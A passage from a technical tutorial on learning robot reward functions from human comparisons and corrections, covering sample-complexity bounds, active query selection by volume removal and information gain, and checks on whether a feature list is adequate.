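Because the constant C is unspecified, the formula can't give the number of comparisons by itself, but it can be used to scale up from a pilot study. If 30 comparisons are enough for three features, about 60 should be enough for six, other things being equal. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can avoid the growth with d in the worst case. The number of labels needed therefore grows faster with the number of features for comparisons than for demonstrations, where the growth may be only logarithmic.

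The formula also depends on which pairs people see. If both options in every pair tilt the cup equally, no number of answers will reveal the weight on tilt. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with just four options in which the fitted reward leads to an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the program has. An option that people have rarely compared can get far too high a score by chance, and a planner will then choose it. They fix this by scoring each option by the lowest reward it gets under any weights that fit the answers reasonably well. In the four-option problem, the loss then shrinks as 1/√n.

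### Easy questions and close calls

The constant depends strongly on the range of the rewards. If R is the largest reward an option can have, the required number of comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' bound is proportional to (2 + e^R + e^−R)², which is about 26 for R = 1 and 22,600 for R = 5. When one option is far better, people nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

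Later work shows that a learner can avoid this exponential growth by choosing its questions. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm for which the number of labels needed no longer grows exponentially with the reward range. Earlier researchers had suspected this might be impossible. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, remove the dependence in a different setting. In each round, their program asks about the pairs it is most uncertain about and drops options that are unlikely to be the best, so later questions compare options that are increasingly close in value.

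Regret also falls faster as the reward estimate improves if the best option usually wins by a clear margin, as Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. Without such a margin, cutting the squared error of the reward to an eighth only halves their bound on regret. With a very clear margin, the bound falls to nearly an eighth. Asking about close calls is still useful for measuring a reward precisely, but a rough reward is enough to find the best option when it is far ahead.

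### When only a few features matter

A designer who lists many candidates usually expects most of them to be irrelevant. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show what this is worth for comparisons. If only q of the d weights differ from zero, the best achievable squared error falls from the order of d/n to the order of

q · ln(d/q) / n

For five relevant features out of 100, this replaces 100 with 15, a saving of roughly a factor of seven. The factor is approximate because the constants differ between the two cases. For five relevant features out of 15, the saving is less than a factor of three.

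Reaching this rate exactly would mean fitting every possible set of q features, which takes 75 million fits for five features out of 100. A more practical method is an *ℓ1 penalty*, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the quantity that the program minimises. This pushes small weights to zero. The method nearly matches the best rate if the features aren't too strongly correlated. Otherwise, Yao and colleagues can only guarantee a squared error that shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. This matters for robots because features such as path length and duration are often correlated.

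Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on comparisons between a language model's answers. They froze the model and used the 2,048 numbers from its second-to-last layer as features. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%. With 800 comparisons, only about 90 features had non-zero weights, and with 3,200, about 150 did. When they trained the whole model, the gain fell to 0.9%. The penalty seems to reduce the need for labels most when the features are fixed and labels are scarce.

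### Numerical ratings

People can also rate each option with a number. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask whether a program should fit these ratings directly or fit the differences between ratings given in the same situation. Suppose a person rates everything lower in a cluttered kitchen, and no feature measures clutter. Direct fitting then has a representation error, which taking differences removes because the clutter affects both ratings equally. The effect of a missing feature for distance to a laptop wouldn't cancel, since one route may pass closer to the laptop than the other.

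For weighted sums, neither approach is always better. Differences between options can vary less than the features themselves, which makes the weights harder to estimate. For a finite list of candidate rewards, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, as in the counting argument for the mug task. Part of the error here depends on the number of situations, not the number of ratings, so ten ratings in each of ten kitchens are less useful than one pair in each of 50.

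### Without a fixed list of weights

If the reward isn't a weighted sum of listed features, quantities other than d describe how much there is to learn.

For kernel methods, such as the Gaussian process in the mini-golf example, Kayal and colleagues use the *maximum information gain* Γ, the most information that T answers could provide about the reward. The total regret of their method over T comparisons grows as √(ΓT), so the average regret falls as √(Γ/T), the same form as √(d/n) with Γ in place of d. Γ grows only with powers of ln T for very smooth rewards, but with a power of T for rougher ones and for kernels that approximate wide neural networks. They also show that learning from comparisons requires the same order of samples as learning from numerical scores, even though each comparison contains less information.

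*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends this to whole movements in an environment that the program also has to learn, with one comparison per pair of movements. Under its regret bound, halving the average regret multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 33 with two inputs and 130 with three, for a commonly used level of smoothness (a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2). For a weighted sum, halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons.

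Other bounds cover any class of rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the *bracketing number*, the number of pairs of upper and lower limits needed to enclose every reward in the class at a given precision. *LEASE* (2024) estimates this measure at roughly d for weighted sums. When the program chooses its own questions, *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) adds the *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest series of questions in which earlier answers never determine the next one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) combines similar quantities in a bound on total regret that grows with ln T, whereas earlier bounds grew with √T.

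| Form of the reward | What sets the number of comparisons | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of M candidates (numerical ratings) | ln M | Lee, Kim and colleagues |
| Weighted sum of d features | d | Zhu and colleagues |
| Weighted sum in which q of d features matter | q ln(d/q) | Yao and colleagues |
| Smooth function, fitted with a kernel | maximum information gain Γ | Kayal and colleagues |
| Deep network | number of inputs and smoothness | Luo and colleagues |

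For deep networks, Luo and colleagues prove that the squared error of the reward falls at least as fast as

n^(−b/(d + 2b))

up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the number of inputs and b is the smoothness of the true reward, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. With b = 2 and three inputs, halving the squared error takes 11 times as many comparisons. With the 27 inputs of the cup task it takes 46,000 times as many. A weighted sum needs twice as many, whatever the length of the list.

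Network size also matters. Luo and colleagues trained networks ranging from 64 parameters to 20 million on 16,384 simulated comparisons with ten inputs. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a wide range of sizes came close to the best result. The exact size therefore seems less important than the number of inputs.

These rates apply to the hardest smooth reward that fits the description, and real rewards are usually much simpler. Under the formula with b = 2, halving the squared error for the 28,224 pixel values of an Atari game would require multiplying the number of comparisons by a number with more than 4,000 digits. Christiano and colleagues trained useful rewards on those inputs with 5,500 comparisons. The theory explains why a network can need far more labels than a weighted sum, but only experiments can show how many it needs on a particular task.

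## Learning feature weights from comparisons and corrections

The formulas for comparisons mostly assume that somebody else picked the pairs. A program that has a feature list can choose its own questions, a technique called *active querying*, and then it often needs only a few dozen answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the weights. With no prior knowledge, every list of weights of length 1 or less is equally likely.
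2. Find a pair of movements whose comparison should teach the program as much as possible about the weights.
3. Show the pair to the person and update the distribution by Bayes' rule.
4. Stop if no remaining question is worth the person's time. Otherwise go back to step 2.

After a few updates, no simple formula describes the distribution, so the program represents it by a sample of possible weights. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a sample of 1,000.

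### Two updates by hand

Suppose a driving reward has two features, speed and distance to the car ahead, and the program considers only four sets of weights. In the first comparison, drive A is 2 units faster than drive B and 2 units closer, and the person picks B. In the second, drive A is 4 units faster but only 1 unit closer, and the person picks A.

| Weights (speed, distance) | Start | Chance of first answer | After first answer | Chance of second answer | After second answer |
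| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| (0.87, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

With the weights in the third row, A's reward minus B's is 0.5 × 2 − 0.87 × 2 = −0.74, so the Bradley-Terry model gives B a 68% chance of being preferred. Multiplying the prior, 0.25, by 0.68 and dividing by 0.5, the sum of these products over all four rows, gives 0.34. The second update multiplies 0.34 by 0.76 and divides by the new sum, 0.59, which gives 0.44.

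After the first answer, the program's best guess was that the person cared only about distance. The second answer made that unlikely, because such a person would probably have refused to move closer, however much speed they gained. All four sets of weights kept a probability above zero, because people sometimes click the wrong button.

### Why a few dozen answers can be enough

Each answer carries at most one bit, so the counting argument from the mug task also gives a lower limit here. Four weights have only three degrees of freedom, because their overall size doesn't affect which movement is better. Fixing each of the three to within 5% of its range means telling apart about 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 directions, which takes any method at least log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 answers on average, even if the person never makes a mistake.

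For d features and a precision of ε, the limit is (d − 1) · log₂(1/ε) answers. At 5% precision, each extra feature adds about 4.3 answers. Halving the error for four weights adds only three. But in Zhu and colleagues' bound, which covers noisy answers about pairs the learner didn't choose, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

Real answers provide much less than one bit each. If people reverse one answer in ten, the program needs 25 answers instead of 13. The first driving question above gave only 0.28 bits, because a person with mixed preferences would have found it hard to choose. At that rate the program would need 46 answers, which would take 34 minutes at 44 seconds per comparison. A reward network can't get more than one bit from an answer either, and it has far more possible rewards to tell apart.

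### Volume removal and batches

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose questions by *volume removal*. If a set of weights gave the person's answer a 12% chance, the update removes 88% of that set's probability before rescaling. The removed volume is the total probability removed across all the sets. The program must choose a question before the person answers, so it scores each pair by the smaller of the volumes the two answers would remove, and asks about the pair with the highest score. In the driving example, either answer to the first question removes half the total probability, which is the highest possible score. For the second question, answer A removes 41% and answer B removes 59%, so the score is 41%.

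The program creates pairs by searching over continuous driving manoeuvres that obey the car's physics, instead of picking from a ready-made list. In a driving simulator, it learned the reward faster than methods that didn't actively select questions or didn't construct new manoeuvres. The researchers also proved a limit on the number of questions needed.

The search is slow, however, and the person has to wait for it. Bıyık and Sadigh reduced the wait by generating ten questions at a time. Their program draws 500,000 random pairs once and keeps the 200 whose answers are hardest to predict. Because the top ten of these would be nearly identical, the program repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one, until ten are left.

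| Task | Features | Seconds per question, one at a time | Seconds per question, batches of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 4 | 79 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 177 | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 96 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 3 | 189 | 4.1 |
| Tossing a ball | 4 | 149 | 3.9 |

Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that some of this saving comes from using a fixed pool of pairs, since the slower method searched a continuous space. Batches also make less use of each answer, because the program can't use the first answer in a batch to improve the second question. Their guarantee allows ten times as many questions in the worst case. In an artificial test system, batches needed somewhat more answers than single questions but fewer than random ones. In Lunar Lander and ball tossing, the single-question method did poorly, probably because its search got stuck on bad questions.

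Ten people then answered 150 questions for driving and for tossing. The driving features were staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed, and about 100 were enough for the tossing reward to stabilize. These figures are five to eight times the theoretical minimum for four weights, and they are rough because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

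### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a flaw in volume removal. If the program asks someone to compare a movement with itself, every set of weights predicts a 50–50 answer. Either answer then removes half the volume, so the question gets the highest possible score even though the program learns nothing from it. Volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at some other question first.

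Nearly identical movements cause the same problem. If the speed a person prefers for a robot could be anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s, volume removal favours asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, because the answer would cut the range in half. But nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest expected *information gain*:

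gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be, given their weights. A good question has a large first term and a small second one. For the identical pair, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the first driving question, the gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. If the two drives differed three times as much on both features, the gain would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 bits. Volume removal gives all three questions the same score.

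The two rules take about the same computing time. Bıyık and colleagues compared them on four tasks: an artificial system, driving, tossing and reaching with a Fetch robot. They simulated 100 people per task, and learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

Adding an "about equal" button further reduced wrong answers. In the answer model, a person comparing two equally good movements presses it 46% of the time, and less often as the difference in reward grows. The program can also learn from these answers.

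In their user studies, 15 people answered questions about the simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about the Fetch robot. The questions included 15 chosen by each rule, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on all the tasks. For driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions. This is good evidence for information gain over volume removal, though the studies didn't include questions chosen at random.

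Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The designer sets a threshold in bits for each question, and the program stops when no question's expected gain exceeds its threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, for example, it would ask the first driving question but not one worth 0.05 bits. Setting the threshold is difficult, since it means deciding how much information justifies taking a person's time. Bıyık and colleagues tuned theirs on 100 simulated people before testing it on 100 others.

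Both terms depend on the model of how people answer. Under Bradley-Terry, a larger difference in reward always makes a question easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also answer unreliably when two options are too different to compare. In their model, answers become noisier as the options get further from what the person wants, so their program tends to select pairs that are moderately far apart. This correction seems sensible when the feature list is long, because two movements can easily differ in ten ways at once.

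### Asking which feature decided it

After comparing two movements, a person usually knows why they chose one. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) ask people for their choice and then for the feature most responsible for it. Their driving reward has seven features: closeness to the lane centre, distance from the road edge, heading, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane and not reversing. In their model, the chance that a person names a feature rises with the feature's weight multiplied by how much it differs between the two drives.

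A comparison gives at most 1 bit. Naming one of seven features as well can add up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, for a total of up to 3.8. Specifying seven weights at 5% precision takes at least 26 bits, which is more than twenty comparisons alone can provide. Seven comparisons could be enough if each came with a named feature and every answer carried the maximum information.

Ten people answered 20 questions of each type. They then compared the two learned driving styles in ten new situations and picked the one learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. In an earlier pilot, people's choices were also more consistent when they had to name a feature. By the fitted models' estimate, when two drives differed in reward by 1, people picked the better one about 83% of the time without the extra question and over 99% with it. The extra question may have made people think harder, but the program also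 chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

The second answer, the named feature, is sometimes redundant. In the two-feature driving example, somebody who picks the slower drive that keeps more distance must have cared more about distance than speed. Basu and colleagues treat the choice and the named feature as independent evidence, which would count the same information twice here.

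They also tested an "I don't know" option for the second question. In a simulation with one true reward, it raised the probability on weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to at least 0.8 after 40 questions. But when the program also predicted who would say "I don't know" and chose its questions accordingly, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers suspected that volume removal works badly with this kind of model. The simplest version, which lets people skip questions and ignores the skipped ones, therefore seems best.

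The method requires features that people can understand and name. That rules out most features inside a neural network.

### Learning from a push

For corrections, the person decides when to teach. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, update the weights while the robot is still moving:

1. The robot plans the best path for its current weights.
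2. When the person pushes the arm, the program spreads the push smoothly along the path. The deformed path is its estimate of what the person wanted.
3. The program treats this path as a choice that is more likely the higher its reward, minus a penalty for the person's effort.
4. It finds the most probable weights, given all the pushes so far and a starting guess, and plans a new path.

After some approximations, step 4 reduces to one line:

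new weights = old weights + α · (feature totals of the deformed path − feature totals of the planned path)

Here α reflects how far the true weights might be from the starting guess. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0 on the laptop feature and −0.5 on height. A push lowers the total for the laptop feature from 2.0 to 0.5, but also lifts the arm slightly, which raises the total for height from 2.0 to 2.6. With α = 0.4, the laptop feature's weight becomes 0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.6, as the person intended. The weight on height becomes −0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.26, so the robot's penalty on height falls by about half, which the person did not intend.

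*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by updating only one feature's weight per correction, because people rarely push in exactly the direction that changes only the feature they want to correct. If the program attributes the push in the example to the laptop, the weight on height stays at −0.5. However, a person who wants to correct two features has to push at least twice.

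The earlier study had ten participants, all with technical backgrounds. They had to make a robot arm hold a cup upright, carry it closer to the table or keep it away from a laptop. They tried each task twice with a learning robot and twice with one that went back to its original path after every push. With the learning robot, people pushed for less time and with less force, and the resulting movements were closer to the target. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it any more predictable.

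These results show that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them. They provide little evidence about longer feature lists, because the reward in each task had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. The program keeps a single best guess instead of a distribution, so it has no measure of uncertainty for choosing questions or deciding when to stop.

### Features that depend on context

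A fixed feature can't express a preference that changes with the situation. Distance to a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is off, so a single weight on distance ends up as a compromise that is wrong in both cases. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps the designer's features but passes each one through a small network that also takes the whole state as input. The network outputs a *calibrated feature*, and the reward is a weighted sum of these. When the stove is off, the calibrated distance should be the same everywhere.

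To train the networks, people compare two states on one feature at a time. For example, they choose the state in which the robot better respects the distance to the stove, or answer that the two are equal. Ordinary comparisons then set the weights.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated three tasks in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features and a state of 23 numbers, two of which described the context, such as stove heat and cup fullness. The competing methods were networks with a shared internal representation, trained on up to 50 different rewards. Every method first received 100 questions if one feature depended on context, or 300 if all three did, and then learned ten new rewards.

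After five further comparisons, the calibrated features predicted 75% to 86% of simulated choices correctly, 4 to 15 percentage points more than the best rival method. The smallest gains came when all three features depended on context. Overall, the researchers report that the rivals needed ten times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. That figure leaves out the first 100 or 300 questions. Those questions make up most of the labels needed for a single reward, so the tenfold reduction matters mainly to someone who will reuse the features for many rewards or users. When only one feature depended on context, the researchers also specified which one for their method, so all 100 questions could be about that feature.

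Twelve people then taught the robot how the heat of a stove and the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from the stove and from a person. The researchers expected 100 questions about one feature to take 8 to 10 minutes. Participants rated how well the result matched their preference on a scale from 4 to 28:

| Questions answered | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (original feature) | 12.3 |
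| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

About 50 questions per feature therefore seem to be enough, but the participants judged pictures of the learned features, not a robot acting on a learned reward. For distance to a person, six of the 12 participants gave the same general description of what they wanted and the other six described five variants, so features calibrated for one person may not suit another.

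In the simulations, some networks failed to learn that a feature stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty. Random pairs rarely included those states. Choosing the questions actively might fix this, but the study didn't test it.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Many systems estimate feature weights from a few demonstrations, then refine them with comparisons. The initial weights can be wrong if the demonstrator wasn't paying attention to some feature. For example, if a person carelessly carries a mug close to somebody, the program infers that they want it there, and the first few comparisons are needed to correct that mistake.

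Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups before asking anything. A statistical test on the variation in the demonstrations separates well-taught features from poorly taught ones, and a language model, asked ten times about each feature, votes on which are irrelevant. The program then edits its distribution over the weights:

- **Well taught:** it keeps what the demonstrations suggested.
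- **Poorly taught:** it discards that and treats all values as equally likely.
- **Irrelevant:** it pulls the weight towards zero, more strongly the more the votes agree.

The remaining uncertainty is now mostly about the poorly taught features, so the ordinary information-gain rule asks about those without further instruction.

In simulation, the 20 best movements under the learned reward scored on average 13.0% higher after five questions than with the standard method, and 11.3% higher after ten, across 20 combinations of task and poorly taught features. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one combination, where the poorly taught features were the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at that person. Removing only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit comes from discarding misleading evidence.

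The program can also point out what is still uncertain, for example by prompting people to focus on the distance to the laptop. In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, the edited distribution and this explanation each improved the learned reward, and combining them worked best. The explanation also cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, the researchers gave the program the correct grouping of features, and the careless demonstrations came from a simulated teacher. The study therefore didn't test whether the program can find the neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

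If the program wrongly groups a well-taught feature with the poorly taught ones, it discards a good estimate and has to relearn it from new questions. Explanations can also do harm after many questions. Someone who attends only to the laptop never reveals how much it matters compared with spilling the coffee. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse.

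### Signs of trouble

Trivial questions are the easiest failure to spot. If people often press "about equal" or say they can't see a difference, the program is probably choosing pairs that are too similar. A designer can check this before collecting any answers by printing the feature differences and expected information gain for the first 20 questions.

Unrealistic movements are harder to avoid. A car under random controls may swerve or reverse in ways nobody would want, leaving people to choose between two absurd options. Basu and colleagues therefore built their pool of 7,000 questions only from drives that were optimal for some plausible reward, after removing rewards that encouraged crashes. But Merker and colleagues warn that rewards learned only from acceptable movements tend to overrate behaviour that people would reject. They showed their pairs in simulation partly so that they could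 include bad movements, which a real arm can't perform safely.

The pool can also contain too few useful movements. In Merker and colleagues' kitchen test, a robot arm carried a knife past a stove and a cat. Few of the stored movements stayed clear of both, so few of the possible questions helped the program learn how to balance the two. If the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife still passed too close to it after ten questions with the standard method.

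When a person's answers are inconsistent, the distribution over weights stays wide. If someone answers the same question both ways, weights that gave the first answer an 88% chance assign the two answers together a probability of 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.11, while weights that predicted 50–50 assign them 0.25. Contradictions therefore push the weights towards zero. Repeating a few questions during the session measures inconsistency directly and takes little extra effort.

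In the ball-tossing study by Bıyık and Sadigh, one group's weights remained much less certain than the others' after 150 answers, because these people didn't know how to judge a ball that landed between the two baskets. A missing feature can have the same effect, since people who consistently follow a rule that the features can't express will look erratic to the program. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that keeping a full distribution over the weights doesn't solve this problem. The distribution only compares the available weights with each other, and it sums to one even when all of them are wrong.

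## Checking whether the feature list is good enough

When a feature-based reward predicts a person's answers badly, the person may be answering carelessly, the list may lack a feature, or the weighted sum may be the wrong function of the features it has. A designer can separate these causes with six checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Repeat some questions to see how consistent the person is.
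2. Hold back some answers and count how many the fitted reward predicts.
3. Refit the same answers with a more flexible function of the same features.
4. Refit them with an extra feature that a small network learns from the state.
5. For demonstrations and corrections, test whether any weights explain the input well.
6. Put the robot's behaviour next to what the person wanted, and name the difference.

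The third and fourth checks reuse answers that the designer already has.

### How well any reward could do

Suppose a person gives the same answer to a repeated question 82% of the time. If they pick the option they really prefer with probability q, the two answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so q is about 0.9. We then can't expect any reward to predict much more than 90% of this person's answers. If a weighted sum of the features predicts 88%, new features can improve it only a little, but if it predicts 70%, it probably has a problem. People who remember their first answer will agree with themselves too often, so the repeated questions should be spaced well apart.

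A stricter check tests whether any reward at all could fit the preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of preferring A to B equal R(A) − R(B), so the log odds add up to zero around a loop from A to B to C and back to A. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if this holds for every such loop.

For example, if people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the log odds are 1.39 each, and people should choose A over C 94% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time (log odds 0.41), the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2.37 rather than zero, and neither a longer feature list nor a deep network will remove the conflict. People may be attending to different things in different pairs, and pooling answers from people who want different things can also cause such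 a conflict.

The test needs many answers to the same pairs. With 25 answers for each of the three pairs, the standard error of the sum in this example is about 0.8, so 75 answers are enough to detect the conflict. Passing the test doesn't prove that the answers reflect what people want, because a habit such as always favouring a familiar format fits a Bradley-Terry reward perfectly.

The held-out questions also need to be chosen carefully. In the driving simulator that Bıyık and colleagues used to test Gaussian processes, random controls mostly made the car move slightly forwards and backwards, so a test on random pairs of drives would mainly have measured preferences about those small movements. They therefore built their test set from drives whose features differed by at least a set amount.

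Some apparent errors come from how the program asks the question. In sport, a model that ignores home advantage predicts matches poorly even if its team ratings are accurate. People comparing videos may favour whichever one they see first. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) fits simulated comparisons with and without variables like these, and proposes a measure of which of two models ranks the same data better. Randomising the order of the videos is simpler if the designer can still change the questions.

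### When a weighted sum is the wrong function

The mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues shows how a reward can fail even when its features contain enough information. Each of ten users privately gave the eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the reward's two features.

A weighted sum of speed and angle can't make a middle target the best one. The shot that hits such a target lies halfway between a slightly slower shot and a slightly faster one at the same angle, so its reward is the average of theirs and can't be higher than both. The same is true of any shot that isn't at the arm's limits, so the best shot is always on the edge of the range, normally at a corner, such as the hardest possible shot to the far left.

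This suggests a check that needs no labels. If the planner pushes every feature to its limit under the learned reward, and the person wants something moderate, the reward function is probably wrong. Adding a squared feature can help. For instance, a reward with weights of −1 on speed² and 2v on speed peaks at speed v. But even with squares of both features, the reward can have only one peak inside the range.

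A *Gaussian process* avoids this by starting from a probability distribution over functions instead of weights. Its kernel states how closely the rewards of two shots are related. Leaving out a term that fixes one reference shot's reward at zero, the kernel in this study was

k = exp(−θ · distance²)

where the distance is between the shots' feature values and θ controls how quickly the relation fades. With θ = 1, k is 0.78 for shots 0.5 apart and 0.02 for shots 2 apart. An answer about one shot therefore changes the estimate for similar shots and hardly affects distant ones, which lets the reward have several separate peaks.

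Each user answered 50 questions in shuffled order, 15 for each of three learners and five random ones for testing. The robot then played the best shot according to each learner, and the user rated each shot from 1 to 9.

| Learner | Questions | Test answers predicted | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | chosen by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | random | 62% | 5.1 |
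| Weighted sum | chosen by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The first learner did significantly better than the other two on both measures. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers in total, so the gap between 74% and 62% is six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence. The last two learners predicted equally well, but the weighted sum produced much worse shots. The weighted sum did well only when a user's favourite target was near the edge.

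The researchers chose a task that a weighted sum can't do, so the mini-golf result is weak evidence of how often this problem occurs. Their simulations of driving and ball tossing were more balanced. When the true reward was a second-degree polynomial of the features, the Gaussian process did better, and the weighted sum's results varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the weighted sum learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it. A designer who compares the two after only a few answers may therefore see the weighted sum win just because it has less to learn. A clear win for the Gaussian process is more informative, if it holds on answers the program didn't train on.

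Gaussian processes become slow to compute with many inputs, so this check suits short lists. It also can't find a preference that depends on something outside the list, such as the heat of the stove in the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues. If the held-out errors occur mostly in one situation, such as when the stove is on, the designer should add that situation to the inputs before trying more complicated functions.

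### Adding one learned feature

If a more flexible function doesn't help, a small network can be trained to find a feature missing from the list. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues started with four hand-coded driving features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They added a fifth, the output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The network's four inputs were the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. The network had about 600 parameters, and the reward was still a weighted sum of the five features.

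Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of drives. The program trained a separate network for each person on 70 of these answers and used the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs. Each person then answered the same 75 test questions. With the learned feature, accuracy rose for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The exception, user 3, already had the highest accuracy with the hand-coded features.

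The smallest gains are only one or two test answers and could be chance. But if the extra feature made no difference, at least 14 of 15 people would improve in only about one in 2,000 such studies. The best drives for almost all users were nearly identical with the hand-coded features, but differed from person to person when the learned feature was added. All of these new drives except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions. An extra feature can therefore do harm when the list was already good enough, which is a reason to keep it only if it improves the held-out predictions.

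The network's higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that the feature list lacked information, because the network's inputs largely overlapped with the quantities behind the hand-coded features. For user 1, the learned feature peaked sharply for driving straight ahead, where the designers had used a smooth sine curve, so the problem there was the hand-coded function. The same user's network was also missing an input. It received only the distance to the other car, so it scored positions in front of and behind that car identically. The designers discovered this when they plotted the learned feature and noticed that it was implausibly symmetrical. After they added an input that distinguished the two positions, the network showed that this user preferred to be in front.

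The study probably tested the learned feature under harder conditions than necessary. The program chose its questions using only the hand-coded features, and each question compared drives that some weighting of those features would favour. The test questions used similar drives. Nothing in this process favoured pairs of drives that tied on all four features, although such pairs would show most clearly what the list leaves out.

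A designer can test the list with pairs of movements that have the same total for every listed feature. Any weighted sum of the features predicts a 50–50 answer for these pairs, so a person who firmly prefers one movement must be responding to something that isn't on the list. To check for firm preferences, the designer can ask about ten pairs twice, swapping the positions of the two movements the second time. An indifferent person would choose the same movement both times in about five pairs, and would do so in nine or ten pairs only about 1% of the time. The test needs only 20 answers, but the designer has to find movements that have the same totals and still look different.

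### Testing whether any weights explain the input

Demonstrations and corrections allow another test, which can work with only a few examples. Bobu and colleagues developed it in their 2020 study of the robot whose features left out distance to the table. An ordinary learner fixes β, the person's reliability, and estimates only the weights, but their method estimates both together. If every set of weights fits best with a low β, the person's behavior looks almost random under any goal the features can express, and the program flags a possible problem with the feature list.

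The program keeps the length of the weights fixed at 1, because their overall size would otherwise do the same job as β.

In a small version of the cup task, the list contains only a cost for height and a cost for being near the laptop. Four routes are possible:

- **Low across the laptop:** height 0, laptop 2
- **Middle:** height 1, laptop 1
- **High around the laptop:** height 2, laptop 0
- **High across the laptop:** height 2, laptop 2

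The table gives the probability of two of these routes for three sets of weights and three values of β.

| Weights on | High around, β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 | High across, β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| height only | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| laptop only | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| both equally | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

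If the person goes high around the laptop, the second row fits that route very well with β = 3. Suppose instead that the person wants to keep the cup away from their own body, and the only route that does this goes high across the laptop. This route is bad for both listed features, so every row fits it best with β = 0.1. If all nine combinations start out equally likely, three such demonstrations raise the probability of β = 0.1 to 96%.

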